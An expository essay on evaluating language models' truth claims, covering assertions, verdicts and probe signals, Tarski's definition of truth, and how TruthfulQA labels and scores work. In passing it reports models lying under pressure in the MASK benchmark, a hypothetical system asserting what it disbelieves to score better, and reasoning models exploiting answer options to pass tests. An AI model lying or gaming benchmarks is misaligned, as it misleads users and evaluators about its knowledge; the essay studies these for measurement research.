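# Evaluating language models' claims of truth against a fixed definition of truth

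## What is checked when a language model says something is true

A language model is a computer program that produces text, much of it statements of fact. Researchers and companies test how many of those statements are true. In most tests, they write down the right answers beforehand, run the model on the questions, and count how often its answers match. This assumes that "true" has a settled meaning. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth exactly, using a rule laid down in advance for a whole language, but he worked with the formal languages of logic and mathematics. Language models learn from ordinary text, and evaluators count at least three different things as a model's claim that something is true.

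### How a model comes to answer questions

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the two stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text badly. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After "The city of Riga is in", it gives a high probability to "Latvia", because sentences with that beginning usually continue with that word. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. They do this partly by rewarding answers that people prefer and partly, in fields like mathematics and programming, by rewarding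 answers they can verify as correct.

Pre-training rewards a model for producing text that resembles its training text, which is not quite the same as producing true text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, are the clearest case because no pattern helps to predict them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the base model to make up at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

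A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains them in plain terms. Each new text produces new activations, while the model's weights stay the same. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record its activations.

### Assertion, verdict, internal signal

When asked "In which country is Riga?", a language model may output "Riga is in Latvia", which is an assertion. When asked whether the sentence "Riga is in Latvia" is true or false, it may output "true", which is a verdict. Only the verdict contains the word "true", but both outputs amount to the claim that Riga is in Latvia.

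The third kind of claim involves no output. Researchers feed a sentence into the model and look for a mark of truth in the activations. They often use sentences about cities. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" to make one true and one false sentence for each city, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Riga as an example. Such studies have found that the activations for true and false statements fall into separable regions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this result. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. When the probe classifies "Riga is in Latvia" as true, they speak of an internal truth signal. This is a claim only in a loose sense, because the model has not stated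 anything and the researcher is interpreting its activations.

Only sincere assertions are claims of truth. A model that writes a short story in which Riga is in Estonia has not claimed that Riga is in Estonia. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's views. Role-play and persuasive essays written on request are performative.

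If the three kinds always agreed, nobody would need to keep them apart. They often disagree, and by a lot. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of old basketball games. For games from around 2013 it produced the right score about 50% of the time. When they proposed a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. So if two people bring rival scores for the same game, one of them right, the model backs only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In about 10% it accepts both. (These figures equal the products of the two rates, so they treat the two verdicts as independent, which may not hold for a real pair of questions.)

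Accepting both scores is odd, since a game has only one final score. Davidson and colleagues deliberately produced the same behavior in smaller models by training them on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and then on text in which the answer had changed. The models then asserted the new answer, but when asked for a verdict on each answer, they confirmed both the old one and the new one.

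The gap may exist partly because producing a right answer is harder than recognising one. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this, using a model's own probabilities to sort valid statements from errors. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Under conditions that roughly hold after pre-training, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate in this sorting. This result is consistent with the basketball scores, although the sorting is not a verdict in the sense above, because nobody asks the model anything.

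Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured all three kinds of claim on one scale. For each question they collected right and wrong answers and gave every answer a score, and then they computed the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher. With "Latvia" as the right answer and "Estonia", "Lithuania" and "Finland" as the wrong ones, a score that puts Latvia above two of the three earns 2/3. They took the score from three places:

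- the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces (assertion);
- the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct (verdict);
- the output of a probe on the activations (internal signal).

Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the probe ranked answers better than either of the other two measures. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who looked only at assertions would have concluded that the model had no trace of those answers. However, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers,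 an advantage the other two measures did not have.

### Truthfulness, honesty and accuracy

A model can fail in its assertions because it has the facts wrong, or because it outputs something other than what it has. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, drew the distinctions that later work mostly builds on. For any sentence S:

- a system is *truthful* if it asserts S only when S is true;
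- it is *honest* if it asserts S only when it believes S;
- it is *undeluded* if it believes S only when S is true.

Evaluators take a minimal view of truth, on which "S" is true if and only if S. A system is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both is truthful, because everything it asserts is true. A truthful system might still not be honest, because it might assert a truth that it does not believe. Evaluators rarely find a wholly undeluded system, so they measure how undeluded a model is by its accuracy, which is the share of its beliefs that match the reference answers.

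The combinations for Riga look like this:

| | Assertion matches belief | Assertion does not match belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief right** (Riga is in Latvia) | "Riga is in Latvia": honest and right | "Riga is in Estonia": dishonest and wrong |
| **Belief wrong** (Riga is in Estonia) | "Riga is in Estonia": honest and wrong | "Riga is in Latvia": dishonest and right |

Evans, in a call for research proposals on the subject, gives a plausible example of the bottom right cell, though the cell looks contrived. In the example, a system believes the Earth is flat but asserts that it is round in order to do better on science quizzes. Landing in this cell also takes some luck, because a model with the wrong belief about Riga could equally have asserted "Riga is in Lithuania" and been both dishonest and wrong. A test that checks only assertions gives the top left and bottom right cells the same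 mark.

Models that are about equally accurate can differ widely in honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scored two Anthropic models from that year on both measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 85% and 94%. A test of factual knowledge alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

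Sources use "truthful" and "honest" differently. *Claude's Constitution* calls Claude "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true, which the 2021 usage calls honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) keeps the 2021 usage and defines an honest answer precisely as the one that is most probable given the agent's beliefs. Any agent can be honest in this sense, however little it knows, but not every agent can be truthful.

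It is hard to say what a language model believes. Evans illustrated this with GPT-3, a model from 2020, by asking whether it knows that the answer to a question is "yes" if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommended truthfulness as the standard for AI systems partly because of this difficulty. They also argued that a rule requiring only honesty favours systems that have come to believe convenient falsehoods, since those systems pass every honesty check. Applying the truthfulness standard requires someone to know what is true.

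*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief: the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it gives the same answer on repeated and related questions. If its answers vary, the benchmark records "no belief". This makes honesty measurable, but as the agreement of some assertions with others. The belief in the table above might be something else, such as an internal signal, and the results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the choice of definition would matter.

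### From question to score

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "In which country is Riga?" and the model answers, "Riga is a port on the Baltic and the capital of Latvia." The wording differs from the sentence in the dataset, so a judge, who may be a person or a second model, has to extract the claim "Riga is in Latvia" from the answer. The evaluator compares this claim with the label, which is the verdict the dataset stores as correct. A formula then turns the matches and mismatches over all the questions into a score.

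A view of what "true" means matters chiefly when the model's claim is compared with a label. The label stands in for the fact, and whoever wrote it needed some standard for calling a claim true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) state their standard openly in *TruthfulQA*, a test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They ask for "the literal truth about the real world", and they mark a claim false if it holds only within a tradition such as astrology. The choice of standard hardly matters for the claim about Riga, because every sensible standard gives it the same label.

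Extracting a claim from an answer assumes that the answer says one definite thing. Ren and colleagues use a judge model to extract claims, with strict instructions that "some people say" does not count as taking a position. When they labelled 150 examples by hand instead, the final verdict matched the automatic one in 86.4% of cases.

The formula matters most when the model declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 15 falsely, and says "I don't know" to the other 25. Its plain accuracy is 60%. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, which gives 85%. They point out that a model that answered "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful by this measure, so they score informativeness separately. Leaving out the 25 unanswered questions gives 80%. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the falsehoods that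 remain after post-training to the use of plain accuracy, because "I don't know" scores zero and a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

Honesty scores have the same problem. Ren and colleagues define theirs as one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of their examples and scores about 73%, yet none of the models they show results for was openly honest in more than 46%. Their honesty test also does not use the label. It compares what the model asserts under pressure with what it asserts without pressure, which one could in principle do for questions whose answers nobody knows. The judge must still tell when two answers contradict each other, so the test depends on what the sentences mean, though not on which of them are true.

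For the other two kinds of claim, the procedure is shorter. A verdict needs almost no extraction, since the output is one of two words. For an internal signal, the researcher records the activations, reads a number off the probe, and counts anything above a threshold as "true". The researcher then compares either result with the same label for "Riga is in Latvia" that was used to check the assertion. Someone fixed that label before the model ran, with a sentence in mind, and it stays the same whether the researcher is testing a sentence the model produced, the word "true", or a pattern of activations. This leaves open whether one definition of truth, set in advance, can serve for all three.

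## What a fixed definition of truth provides and what it assumes

In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, Tarski (1944) defined truth for sentences, a choice he made mainly for convenience. People also call beliefs true, and some philosophers apply the word to propositions, meaning what sentences express. The same string of letters can be true in one language and meaningless in another, so Tarski always defined "true" for a particular language. Assertions suit this approach because they are sentences, and verdicts suit it because they refer to sentences. Researchers can't apply the definition to a pattern of activations until they pair the pattern with a sentence.

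### What Tarski asked of a definition

Tarski published his definition in a long Polish monograph in 1933 and summarised it for philosophers in the 1944 paper. The first of his two demands was formal correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, this means the definition should have the form "for every x, x is true if and only if φ(x)", where the condition φ does not contain the word "true", so that the definition is not circular.

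The second demand was material adequacy: the definition should cover exactly the sentences that we would ordinarily call true. A set of lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, points out a puzzle here. If we understand truth too poorly to do without a definition, how would we recognise a correct one? Tarski's answer was a test that works sentence by sentence, using what are now known as T-sentences:

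"Riga is in Latvia" is true if and only if Riga is in Latvia.

The left side of a T-sentence names a sentence and the right side uses it. A reader who knows no Latvian learns something from the T-sentence "'Rīga ir Latvijā' is true in Latvian if and only if Riga is in Latvia", although T-sentences look empty when both sides are in English.

The test itself is Convention T, which Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski's Convention T*, quote in full. A formally correct definition of truth for a language is adequate if two things follow from it:

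- (α) every T-sentence for that language, with a translation of the sentence on the right-hand side;
- (β) the statement that only sentences are true.

Any two definitions that pass the test for a language agree on which of its sentences are true. Tarski did not claim to have found the only right conception of truth. He wrote that he would not be hurt if a congress of truth theorists voted to keep the word "true" for some other notion and call his "frue".

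We cannot shorten all this to one line: for every p, "p" is true if and only if p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* explains that quotation marks turn whatever is between them into a name, so "p" is just the name of a letter. We cannot substitute sentences for the p inside it, just as we cannot substitute them for the "g" in "Riga".

A definition of this kind involves an object language, whose sentences we judge, and a metalanguage, in which we define truth for those sentences. The metalanguage must have a name for every sentence of the object language, a copy or translation of each, and logical words such as "if and only if". The word "true" belongs only to the metalanguage. In most evaluations both languages are English, which makes the difference easy to miss.

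### A definition for a language with two cities

A list is enough to define truth for a very small language. In *Truth and Proof*, a 1969 article for general readers, Tarski imagines a fragment of English with exactly 1,000 sentences. A sentence x of the fragment is true if and only if x is the first sentence and the first condition holds, or x is the second sentence and the second condition holds, and so on to the thousandth. Every T-sentence for the fragment follows from this definition. But most languages have no longest sentence, so nobody can finish a list for them.

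Consider a language with two names, "Riga" and "Tallinn", one predicate, "is in Latvia", and the words "not" and "and". A name followed by the predicate is a sentence. Putting "not" in front of a sentence makes another sentence, and so does joining two sentences with "and". Two sentences contain neither "not" nor "and", and these rules build infinitely many others from them. Six clauses, modeled on those for a toy language about snow and grass in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), define truth for every sentence in the language.

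1. "Riga" refers to Riga.
2. "Tallinn" refers to Tallinn.
3. An object satisfies "is in Latvia" if and only if it is in Latvia.
4. A name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name refers to satisfies the predicate.
5. "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
6. "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

Take the sentence "Riga is in Latvia and not Tallinn is in Latvia", and call it S. Its T-sentence follows in eight lines:

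- (a) S is true if and only if "Riga is in Latvia" is true and "not Tallinn is in Latvia" is true (clause 6).
- (b) "Riga is in Latvia" is true if and only if the object that "Riga" refers to satisfies "is in Latvia" (clause 4).
- (c) "Riga is in Latvia" is true if and only if Riga satisfies "is in Latvia" (line b and clause 1).
- (d) "Riga is in Latvia" is true if and only if Riga is in Latvia (line c and clause 3).
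- (e) "Tallinn is in Latvia" is true if and only if Tallinn is in Latvia (the same steps, with clause 2 in place of clause 1).
- (f) "Not Tallinn is in Latvia" is true if and only if "Tallinn is in Latvia" is not true (clause 5).
- (g) "Not Tallinn is in Latvia" is true if and only if Tallinn is not in Latvia (lines e and f).
- (h) S is true if and only if Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is not in Latvia (lines a, d and g).

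Line (e) is a correct T-sentence for a false sentence. None of the eight lines required anyone to look at a map.

The six clauses are not yet formally correct, because clauses 5 and 6 have "true" on both sides. The standard remedy uses set theory to define "x is true" as "x belongs to a set of sentences that fits clauses 4 to 6", where the clauses now mention membership of the set instead of truth. This works because exactly one set fits them. Tarski also wanted to avoid undefined words like "refers". In a language this small, we can do that by writing out the cases. "Riga is in Latvia" belongs to the set if and only if Riga is in Latvia, and likewise for Tallinn.

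### Why "every city" needs satisfaction

If we add a variable, x, and the phrase "for every city x", we can write "For every city x, x is in Latvia". Clauses 5 and 6 derive the truth of a long sentence from the truth of the shorter sentences inside it. But the shorter part here, "x is in Latvia", is neither true nor false, because x does not name anything. Corcoran and Weber quote the monograph's statement that composite sentences "are in no way compounds of simple sentences".

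A definition of truth for sentences that begin "For every city x" can't just require that every sentence with a name in place of x be true, because some cities may not have names in the language. If "Riga" were the only name, "For every city x, x is in Latvia" would count as true even though Tallinn is in Estonia.

Tarski's solution was to define satisfaction first and get truth from it. An assignment gives each variable an object, as a kind of temporary name. The assignment that gives Riga to x satisfies "x is in Latvia", and the assignment that gives Tallinn to x does not. The clause for "every" is then:

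An assignment satisfies "for every city x, G" if and only if G is satisfied by that assignment and by every other assignment that differs from it only in the city it gives to x.

The assignment that gives Tallinn to x does not satisfy "x is in Latvia", so no assignment satisfies "For every city x, x is in Latvia". A complete sentence has no variable left for an assignment to fill, so either all assignments satisfy it or none do. The sentence is true if all of them do, and false if none do.

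In the monograph, each assignment is an infinite sequence of objects, with the first object assigned to the first variable, the second to the second, and so on. A formula can have any finite number of variables, and an infinite sequence is always long enough. The order of the objects matters. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pair London, Manchester satisfies "x is a larger city than y", but Manchester, London does not.

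Condition (β) of Convention T requires that only sentences count as true. Every assignment satisfies "not (x is in Latvia and not x is in Latvia)", but this is not a sentence, because x does not name anything. Without the condition, a definition could count it as true. The English translation of the monograph calls the condition "not essential", which Corcoran and Weber find hard to reconcile with the rest of the text.

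### What has to be so, and how to find out

The definition gives the conditions under which a sentence is true, but not a way to find out whether they hold. Tarski gives the example of a book review containing the sentence "Not every sentence in this book is true". Its T-sentence is easy to write down, but to learn whether the reviewer is right, one would have to read the book and check its contents.

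Tarski also wrote in 1944 that the definition implies nothing about when anyone is entitled to assert "snow is white", only that a person who asserts it must also be ready to assert that "snow is white" is true. He conceded to his critics that no general criterion of truth follows from the definition, and thought that probably none would ever be found. Some particular languages are exceptions. For one language about the real numbers, he found a method that both defines truth and works as an algorithm for sorting true sentences from false ones, but nothing similar exists for sentences about cities.

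The main difference between a truth definition and a test's answer key is that the definition gives the condition under which each sentence is true, while the key records whether it is true. To turn Tarski's list for 1,000 sentences into an answer key, someone must check whether each of the 1,000 conditions holds. A mistake in checking makes the key wrong but doesn't affect the definition.

Tarski saw that tests depend on the notion of truth. One of his examples of its use in science is the psychologist who defines an intelligence quotient by counting a person's true and false answers. But he thought truth could be defined precisely only for languages with an exactly specified structure, including which strings of words are sentences. For natural languages, the definition "can have only an approximate character". The approximation consists of replacing the language, or the part of it that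 interests us, with an exactly specified one that differs from it as little as possible. He compared formalised languages to the isolated systems that physicists study even though nothing in nature is perfectly isolated.

The 1969 article gives reasons why English as a whole is hard to treat exactly. English grammar does not settle which strings of words are sentences, since an exclamation may work as a sentence in one setting and not in another. English also has an unlimited number of sentences. The most serious obstacle, in Tarski's view, is that English contains the word "true".

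Some evaluations make the replacement implicitly. The template "The city of [city] is in [country]", which researchers use to look for truth in activations, produces a small, exactly specified fragment of English. Its sentences can be listed, and none of them contains the word "true". A model's free-form answer to a question about Riga doesn't belong to such a fragment. When a judge reduces that answer to "Riga is in Latvia", the judge is making the replacement, and the score doesn't account for anything the judge left out.

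### Six assumptions

The definition itself depends on four assumptions about the object language:

- *Definite meaning.* Each sentence says one determinate thing. In the monograph, Tarski required that the form of an expression settle its sense. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, shows how ordinary English breaks this rule with the sentence "John takes grass", which one speaker may use to say that John Smith smokes marijuana and another to say that John Jones steals lawn material. The toy language would break it too if "Riga" could also refer to the town of that name in New York State.
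- *Two values.* Every sentence is either true or false. Clause 5 makes "not A" true whenever A is not true, and leaves no room for a third case. But the border between Estonia and Latvia runs through the twin town of Valga-Valka. Is the twin town in Latvia? Clause 3 does not help, since it only repeats the question.
- *Constant value.* A sentence keeps its truth value from one occasion to the next, unlike "It is raining in Riga". The philosopher W. V. Quine called sentences that meet this condition eternal sentences.
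- *Separate levels.* Truth for the object language is defined outside it. Otherwise one could write a sentence that denies its own truth, and derive a contradiction from it.

These four are enough for a logician, who specifies a language and then studies it. An evaluator wants to apply the definition to what some speaker, human or machine, actually produces, and that takes two more:

- *Shared meaning.* The speaker's words mean what the evaluator takes them to mean. Convention T asks for a translation on the right-hand side of each T-sentence, and the translation has to be correct. If we translated "Deutschland" as "Bertrand Russell", Field observes, the resulting definition would grossly misrepresent German.
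- *Access.* The evaluator can find out which sentences are in fact true.

Field suggests a way to loosen the requirement of definite meaning. We can ask whether a particular utterance of "John is sick" is true, rather than whether the sentence is. The utterance is true if and only if "sick", as used in it, applies to the person the speaker referred to as "John". The clauses for "not" and "and" need only small changes, and words such as "I" no longer cause trouble. This approach also handles many sentences whose truth value changes. But someone has to work out what each speaker referred to on each occasion, which Field leaves to a separate theory. An evaluator would therefore have to interpret each output instead of settling what sentences mean in the language as a whole.

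### Truth in a structure

Tarski later revised the definition. In the 1933 version, "Riga" and "is in Latvia" come with fixed meanings. In the version that he and Robert Vaught published in 1956, which is now standard in logic, such words have no meaning until we choose a structure. A structure has a collection of objects, called the domain, and assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. We then ask whether a sentence is true in that structure. The table shows three structures, each with only Riga and Tallinn in its domain.

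| | "Riga" refers to | Cities that satisfy "is in Latvia" | "Riga is in Latvia" | "Every city is in Latvia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure A | Riga | Riga | true | false |
| Structure B | Tallinn | Riga | false | false |
| Structure C | Riga | Riga and Tallinn | true | true |

The domain also matters, because "every city" covers only the cities in the domain. If the domain contained only Latvian cities, the last sentence would be true even if no borders changed.

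Mathematicians need this flexibility because a symbol such as "+" stands for different operations in different algebraic systems. The same flexibility also allows a neat account of logical consequence, in which a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every structure where all the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating the 1956 definition as a definition of truth for sentences whose truth value varies with the situation in which people use them.

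The revision therefore relaxes the assumptions of definite meaning and constant value, but it requires a choice of structure. A short story in which Riga is in Estonia has its own structure, in which "Riga is in Latvia" is false. An evaluator who marks a model's answer as simply true has chosen a structure that represents the actual world, presumably as it was on some date, and has assumed that the answer was about that structure. The mathematics does not specify which structure represents the actual world. Tarski used the word "true" more cautiously in 1933. When he let the domain vary, he called sentences "correct" in a domain and kept "true" for the domain that contains every individual.

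### Other accounts of truth

Many philosophers think that an account of truth should do more than Tarski's does. According to the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs from G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell's early work, a fact is made up of things and their properties, such as Riga and the property of being in Latvia, and a true belief has a matching structure. The standing objection is that nobody has fully explained what correspondence is. Negation is also a problem, because it is unclear whether there is a negative fact to which "Tallinn is not in Latvia" corresponds. Tarski's definition does not need one, because clause 5 makes the negative sentence true if the positive one is not true.

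Tarski believed that he had expressed the idea behind the correspondence theory more clearly, and he cited a survey in support. Only 15% of respondents agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

Field accepts that Tarski explained the truth of sentences in terms of what names refer to and what predicates apply to, but he objects that Tarski supplied only a list for reference itself. We learn from the list that "Deutschland" refers to Germany, but not what about people's use of the word makes it refer to Germany. Field wanted a physical explanation of this, perhaps in terms of causes. The lack of one is a serious gap if the speaker is a language model, because Clause 1 pairs "Riga" with Riga for speakers of English but doesn't help us decide whether the pairing also holds for a model's use of the word.

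Primitivists deny that anyone can analyse truth in more basic terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* traces the view to Moore, Russell and Frege. Frege argued that defining truth leads to an endless regress. If truth is correspondence, then to find out whether a sentence is true we must first find out whether it is true that the sentence corresponds to something, and so on. Moore and Russell later gave up primitivism, in Russell's case partly because it left the difference between truth and falsehood mysterious. A primitivist can still accept T-sentences, as axioms about truth instead of consequences of a definition. Tarski saw nothing essentially wrong with this, and recommended it where the metalanguage is too weak to define truth.

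Pluralists such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch hold that sentences can be true in more than one way. "Riga is in Latvia" may be true because it represents how things are, while a moral claim may be true because people are in some sense entitled to assert it. In a test that mixes geography with ethics, the label "true" could then record two different properties. Pluralists can keep the T-sentences for both subjects, but the assumption that every sentence is either true or false is less secure, since there may be moral questions on which nobody is entitled to assert either answer.

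All these views leave room for T-sentences, and Tarski argued that any reasonable view must. Anyone who rejects the T-sentence for "snow is white" has to accept that the sentence is true if and only if snow is not white, which is hard to believe. But this follows only if every sentence is either true or false. Some philosophers identify truth with what we could in principle verify, so they see no reason to call a claim about uranium in an unreachable region of space either true or false. They could reject a T-sentence without accepting Tarski's alternative, but they mostly keep the T-sentences and change the logic instead.

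### The deflationist reply

Deflationists think the T-sentences are all there is to say about truth. In their view, calling "Riga is in Latvia" true is just saying that Riga is in Latvia, and there is no further property for philosophers or scientists to investigate.

Deflationists say we have the word "true" because it lets us make claims we could not otherwise state. Tarski had already given examples, such as "The first sentence written by Plato is true". We cannot simply assert Plato's sentence instead, because we do not know which sentence it was. An evaluation result such as "Of the model's 1,000 answers, 850 were true" has a similar form. It is short for a very long statement about the subjects of those answers, such as cities, scores and birthdays.

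Critics doubt that T-sentences are enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to general laws such as "All consequences of true sentences are true", which T-sentences alone do not establish. Michael Dummett objected that they leave out what the concept of truth is for, since making an assertion means presenting something as true. A person could know every T-sentence for a language and still not know that its speakers are supposed to assert true sentences. Deflationists also have to explain meaning without relying on truth, for example by how speakers use their words, because an account that starts from the conditions under which sentences are true already assumes a richer notion of truth.

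Deflationists have a strong argument that when an evaluation goes wrong, the fault lies in someone's understanding of a sentence or knowledge of the facts, not in Tarski's definition. Suppose a model outputs "Riga is in Estonia" and the evaluator marks it false, but the model uses "Riga" for Tallinn. Then the evaluator misinterpreted the model. If the label was wrong, whoever wrote it did not know the facts. If the sentence was ambiguous, or its truth depended on the date, the evaluator had not settled what the model was claiming. In each case, "Riga is in Latvia" is still true if and only if Riga is in Latvia, and no experiment on a language model could show otherwise.

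The deflationist's reply is right as far as it goes, but an evaluator still has to interpret claims and find out the facts, and the T-sentences help with neither. The reply also does not cover every case. We understand the question of whether Valga-Valka is in Latvia and know exactly where the border runs, but we still have no verdict. Similarly, no amount of interpretation or research settles a sentence that denies its own truth. When the assumptions of definite meaning, constant value, shared meaning or access fail, the problem is one of interpretation or knowledge, as the deflationist says. The assumptions of two values and separate levels can fail even when the evaluator has understood everything and knows all the facts.

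## How benchmarks decide which answers count as true

A truth definition gives the condition under which "Riga is in Latvia" is true, but someone still has to find out whether the condition holds. Evaluators usually do this in advance by building a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a label for each and a rule for computing a score. Nobody rechecks the facts when a model is scored, so the score depends on how carefully the labels were made and, for free-text answers, on the judge.

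### How TruthfulQA got its labels

Lin and colleagues wanted questions that a model would answer falsely because it imitates people, and they called these errors imitative falsehoods. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 made a true but useless remark about glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which cover 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They started with questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Each question has a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones, and a source, often a Wikipedia page.

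TruthfulQA compares its standard of literal truth to the one used for scientific articles. Because even a strict standard does not settle every answer, it gives each statement a truth score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the statement is true. The headline results use a cut-off to turn these scores back into "true" and "false". A rater may give an intermediate score because they are unsure of the facts, or because they know the facts but find the statement vague or slightly inaccurate. "Probability" describes the first case well. In the second case, there may be nothing left to find out, and it is harder to assume that every statement is either true or false.

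The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The model's answers were both truthful and informative for 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person.

Lin and colleagues wrote the questions, chose the labels and marked the answers themselves, so they recruited two outsiders as a check. The first, a validator, chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 of the questions and disagreed with the label on 7. The second, a participant, answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes per question. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the participant's answers false.

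A disagreement can come from an outsider's mistake as well as from a wrong label, so neither figure is a rate of label error. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outsiders were sometimes wrong, perhaps for lack of time. The sample is also small, so 7 disagreements in 100 are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. These uncertainties hardly mattered in 2021, because the best model scored 36 points below the person.

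The labels came up again four years later in the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*. One of TruthfulQA's creators acknowledged that the benchmark contains mistakes and added that almost all benchmarks of this kind do. A critic replied that 60% of the sources for the true labels are Wikipedia. Wikipedia seems fine as a source for questions about cracking your knuckles, but less so for disputed subjects.

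### Choosing the right answer without seeing the question

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form. In the original version, Lin and colleagues computed the probability the model assigned to each reference answer separately, without showing it a list of options. The score was the true answers' share of the total probability. Others later found it easier to show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warn in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that this change could inflate scores.

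Several wrong options may be paraphrases of each other, which can give away the right answer. Suppose the options are "Latvia", "Estonia", "the Republic of Estonia" and "the country governed from Tallinn". Only one option is right, and the last three mean the same thing, so you can tell that the answer is Latvia without knowing that the question was about Riga.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, could reach 79.6% accuracy on TruthfulQA with the question hidden. In response, the benchmark's creators made a version with two options per question, one correct and one incorrect. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that their early evaluations had found little sign of models using shortcuts like this, but that newer models might.

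Offering only two options rules out the odd-one-out trick but leaves other clues. *judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, including its length, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. The classifier can tell true answers from false ones in the two-option version without seeing the question. This is not very surprising, because the true answer to a question that invites a misconception will often be a denial.

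The problem affects more than one benchmark. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. Models trained to reason at length before answering were especially good at using the options.

A multiple-choice score can mislead even when every label is correct, because a model can match a label for reasons unrelated to the fact behind it. Partly for this reason, TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists more than thirty current and retired tests, but not TruthfulQA.

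### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a test in which every question has two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers correctly and *e* the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose that the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model's answer matches the label in two cases. Either both are right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. So:

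measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *a* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.06, this is 0.9212 + 0.0012, or about 0.922, so a model that makes 2 mistakes in 100 appears to make about 8. A perfect model would score 0.94.

If we know *e*, we can undo the damage by solving for *a*:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

But we rarely know *e* well. Suppose a model scores 0.92 on true–false pairs like the ones the TruthfulQA validator saw. Its real accuracy is about 94.7% if 3% of the labels are wrong, and about 98.8% if 7% are. At 14%, the formula gives more than 100%, so either fewer labels are wrong or the model's mistakes aren't independent of the label errors. This uncertainty about *e* was harmless in 2021, but it now leaves open most of what an evaluator would want to know about a strong model.

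Independent label errors at a rate of *e* multiply the accuracy gap between two models by 1 − 2*e*, but on average the better model stays ahead. Errors that the labels share with a model's training data can reverse the ranking. If 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong because they were copied from mistaken web pages, a model that answers every question correctly matches only 940 labels. A model that learned the same 60 errors from those pages, and is right about everything else, matches all 1,000, although its real accuracy is 94%. Wikipedia is a common source of both labels and training text, so some errors of this kind are likely.

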